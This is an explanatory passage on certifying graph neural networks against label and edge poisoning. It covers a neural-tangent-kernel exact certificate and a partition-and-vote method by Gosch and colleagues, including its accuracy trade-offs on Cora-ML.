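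A node that this type of certificate fails to cover may still be robust, whereas an exact certificate determines whether it is. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) provides an exact certificate against an attacker who changes training labels but not edges. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide neural networks learn, to work out what the network would learn from any permitted set of false labels. The calculation is demanding and works only for graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. One finding was that using the graph's structure makes a model more robust to false labels, although it also gives attackers edges to change.

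In their 2026 paper on poisoning certificates, Gosch and colleagues use a method that can handle larger graphs. They divide the edges, the labels or both into groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. Each changed edge or label affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 34 of 50 models vote "honest" and 16 vote "fraudulent", changing (34 − 16)/2 = 9 votes produces only a tie, so the prediction is safe against nine edits if ties count as honest. A fixed rule assigns each edge or label to a group according to the features of its nodes, so the guarantee assumes the attacker can't change features.

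With k groups, the method can never guarantee a prediction against more than k/2 edits, so a strong guarantee requires many groups. That works for large collections of images but badly for graphs, which have few labels and edges to divide. When 40% of the papers in Cora-ML are labelled and there are 281 groups, each model gets an average of four labels to learn seven classes. Even with only 80 groups, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a GCN trained on all the data. When Gosch and colleagues divided the edges instead, using more than 50 groups left almost no edges in any of them. The models then did no better than a network that ignores the graph, which changes to the edges cannot affect anyway.

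To get around this, Gosch and colleagues let each model guess additional labels and links from its own share of the data before it trains. An attacker's edit still affects only one vote, because no model uses another's share. They report much stronger guarantees and competitive accuracy. Each guarantee covers a single prediction. Adding them up over the test set also gives a valid but pessimistic lower limit for an availability attack, because it again assumes the attacker can poison the data differently for every node.
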